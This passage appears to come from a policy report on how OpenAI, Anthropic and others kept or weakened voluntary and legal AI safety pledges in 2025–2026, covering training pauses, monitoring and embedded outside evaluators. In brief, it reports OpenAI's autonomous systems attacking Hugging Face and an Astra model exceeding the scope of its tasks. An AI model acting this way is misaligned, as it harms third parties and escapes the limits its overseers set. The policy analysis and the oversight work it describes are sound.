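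Two leading companies separated their legal promises from their voluntary ones. Anthropic published a compliance document for California in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy apart. OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, designed to meet "baseline legal requirements" in California and under the EU Code. It kept its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law, so breaking that framework alone would probably not violate California's law. OpenAI says the two documents serve different purposes because the laws use their own definitions of catastrophe and apply only to models above a certain size.

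| | Preparedness Framework (voluntary, 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A rival releases a model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own, on conditions | No such exception |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Left out | Included, though the approach is "exploratory" |
| Models still in development | Safeguards required at the Critical level | Mainly covers released models, and some internal use |
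| Outside evaluators | OpenAI will use them if it judges deeper testing necessary and they are available | OpenAI "may" ask them for input |
| Changes to the text | "We expect to continue updating it" | Log of material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |

OpenAI's legal document under the EU Code is weaker than its voluntary framework on development and outside evaluators, as one would expect if fines make companies cautious. But because the Code requires signatories to consider harmful manipulation, the document restores that danger, which OpenAI had removed from its voluntary framework a year earlier. It also has no exception for careless rivals. A fixed legal list seems to have stopped OpenAI from promising less on the subjects the list covers, but to have given it little reason to promise more.

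### Slower training and a shelved model

OpenAI became stricter in the summer of 2026, after its own autonomous systems attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. New monitoring systems were to examine models during training and raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff could not rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they were expected to pause the activity.

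The monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. Accepting a burden like this is better evidence of a deep commitment than a signature, because a company that only wanted to look careful could have chosen a measure that required less computing.

OpenAI's reasons were the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. That level requires safeguards during development as well as before release. By 1 September, OpenAI had confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*. So a threshold the company had written down in advance seems to have affected its behaviour. But OpenAI had a framework before it signed at Seoul, and it cited neither Seoul nor any other joint pledge.

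In the same framework, OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update the document before any of its models became Critical, but it apparently did not. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the rewrite was under way, and the September announcement still directed readers to the 2025 version. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, while the company insisted that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI had named that team in its 2025 report as part of how it kept its commitments.

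In late September OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Kobie (2026) reported in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that the model had not stayed within the scope of its tasks. The decision resembles the Seoul promise to hold back a model that a company cannot make safe enough, but the reported reason was OpenAI's own standards. An agent that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to hold it back.

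Anthropic's delay in November was not prompted by an incident, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend). Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

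Anthropic delayed training on its own nine months after dropping its promise to slow down alone. For at least those weeks, its conduct was stricter than its weakened promise required. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since smaller-scale research continued.

### Outside assessors and two different promises

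The clearest effect of a joint pledge was on outside assessment, and it was mixed. In September 2026 Anthropic promised evaluators much deeper access to its models and safety practices. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to his company's systems on 12 September. On 29 September both companies signed the Washington accord, which requires only that an independent auditor or evaluator check that a company's controls work.

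On 15 October a six-person team from METR began work at Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that they had desks, company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced the arrangement, cited both the company's September promise and the accord. The accord did not introduce the practice, since METR had already examined several companies' internal models in early 2026, as described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

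Anthropic gave METR access but limited what it could publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to protect confidential information that might speed up other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know how much they must take on trust.

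OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms were narrower:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
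- METR is examining the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
- Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, had recommended continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every three months, so the pilots are short by that standard.

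Critics compared the assessments with what Altman had said. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety staff OpenAI had fired, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such assessments and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

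OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's promise, as Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Giving four expert teams access to unreleased models looks generous by the accord's wording, but it looks like a retreat from "employee-like access". The shared pledge may therefore have let OpenAI be judged by a lower standard, one that all six signatories could accept. In this way, a joint pledge can become shallower than a single company's promise even if nobody weakens the pledge's text. This is only one case, though, and OpenAI may have found full access impractical for security reasons. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, shows that OpenAI was already setting limits a week before the accord, including time to fix problems before publication.

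### What set the changes off

| Change | Most likely trigger | Did the company cite a joint pledge? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's clause on rivals, April 2025 | Fear of a less careful developer | No |
| Google's late report, spring 2025 | Early release of a strong model | Only in its defence, after critics did |
| Anthropic's new policy, February 2026 | Rivals and little prospect of regulation | Not as a reason for the change |
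| OpenAI's slower training, August 2026 | Its own security incident and test results | No, but it cited its own framework |
| OpenAI's shelved model, September 2026 | Poor results in safety tests | No |
| METR's access to Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic's own September promise | Yes, the Washington accord |
| OpenAI's assessors, November 2026 | The incident and Anthropic's promise | Yes, the Washington accord |
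| Anthropic's delayed training, November 2026 | Its leaders' wish to slow development | The stated reasons were security and alignment |

No company blamed a longer list of signatories for weakening its promises. That alone proves little, but the dates are better evidence that the growing list was not the cause. The sharpest weakening, at Anthropic, came when the Seoul list had not grown for a year, and Anthropic and OpenAI became stricter in the autumn of 2026 while they were signing new pledges. Competition mattered in nearly every case, but it both weakened and strengthened promises. OpenAI and Anthropic loosened theirs because a rival might be careless, and OpenAI offered deeper access after a rival had done so.

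### What a compliance review could settle

Much of this argument is about facts that only the companies know. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that an independent body check whether a company follows its own framework. The reviewer might be an accounting firm, a specialist such as METR, or both.

A thorough review would first make each promise checkable. OpenAI, for instance, promises to test every covered model before release and send the results to its Safety Advisory Group. A reviewer could list the year's releases, ask for the report on each, and compare its date with the release date. Interviews and technical records would show whether staff had run the tests. The company would then decide how much to publish and whether a failure in a key area should delay a release. A minimal review would rely on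 public documents and organisation charts, and end by acknowledging that a review had taken place.

Such a review could have settled whether Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. It could also separate companies that do the work without publicizing it from those that do nothing, which the scorecards can't do. A rival with a good review could show that its safeguards were real, which would give OpenAI less excuse to lower its own under its clause on rivals.

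Like the auditors under the Washington accord, the proposed reviewer would not judge whether a company's rules are good enough. The proposal leaves that to a separate kind of review, which would need more expert judgement and probably produce more disagreement. A company could also pass by rewriting a rule before breaking it, unless the reviewer uses the version that was in force at the time. Anthropic had promised reviews about once a year, but limited them to procedure.

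Reviews also have drawbacks. Reviewers see confidential information that could be stolen, and Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. Employees may hold back if they think a reviewer will quote them. Some of the expense is the same for small and large companies, so a pledge that required thorough reviews might lose its smaller signatories. This is one of the few cases where a simple trade-off between a pledge's depth and its number of signatories seems likely among AI companies. Requiring reviews only of frontier developers would avoid most of that trade-off.

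### Whether pledges record intentions or create a standard

One possible interpretation of these histories is that the pledges have almost no depth, because companies promise what they already mean to do and revise the promise when they change their minds. OpenAI rewrote its release rule before any rival had forced it to, and Anthropic dropped its promise to stop before it had to keep it. The strict measures of 2026 followed an attack, bad test results and the convictions of particular executives, and the companies that cited the accord had already promised outside scrutiny.

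The other interpretation is that a public promise matters because other people can use it to criticise or regulate companies. British parliamentarians could hold Google to a promise only because it had signed one at Seoul. Korbak and Von Arx could compare OpenAI's programme with what Altman had said. Several companies had already written safety frameworks, so California's legislators could require the rest to follow without inventing the idea. OpenAI also promised to announce any lowering of its safeguards in response to a rival, which makes sense only if it expects people to object.

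The evidence suggests that the pledges made companies' retreats more visible but did little to prevent them. Critics could see each retreat and demanded reasons for it, but their criticism is not known to have led any company to reverse one. Google published its report after three weeks of complaints, but it had already said that a report was coming, so the complaints may not have been the cause. The law has done somewhat better, since OpenAI's legal framework covers manipulation, which its voluntary one had dropped. A company that wanted to cut a safety practice but kept it because of its pledge would be better evidence that pledges change conduct. Such decisions would normally be made in private, so outsiders would learn of them only from staff or from a reviewer with access to the records.
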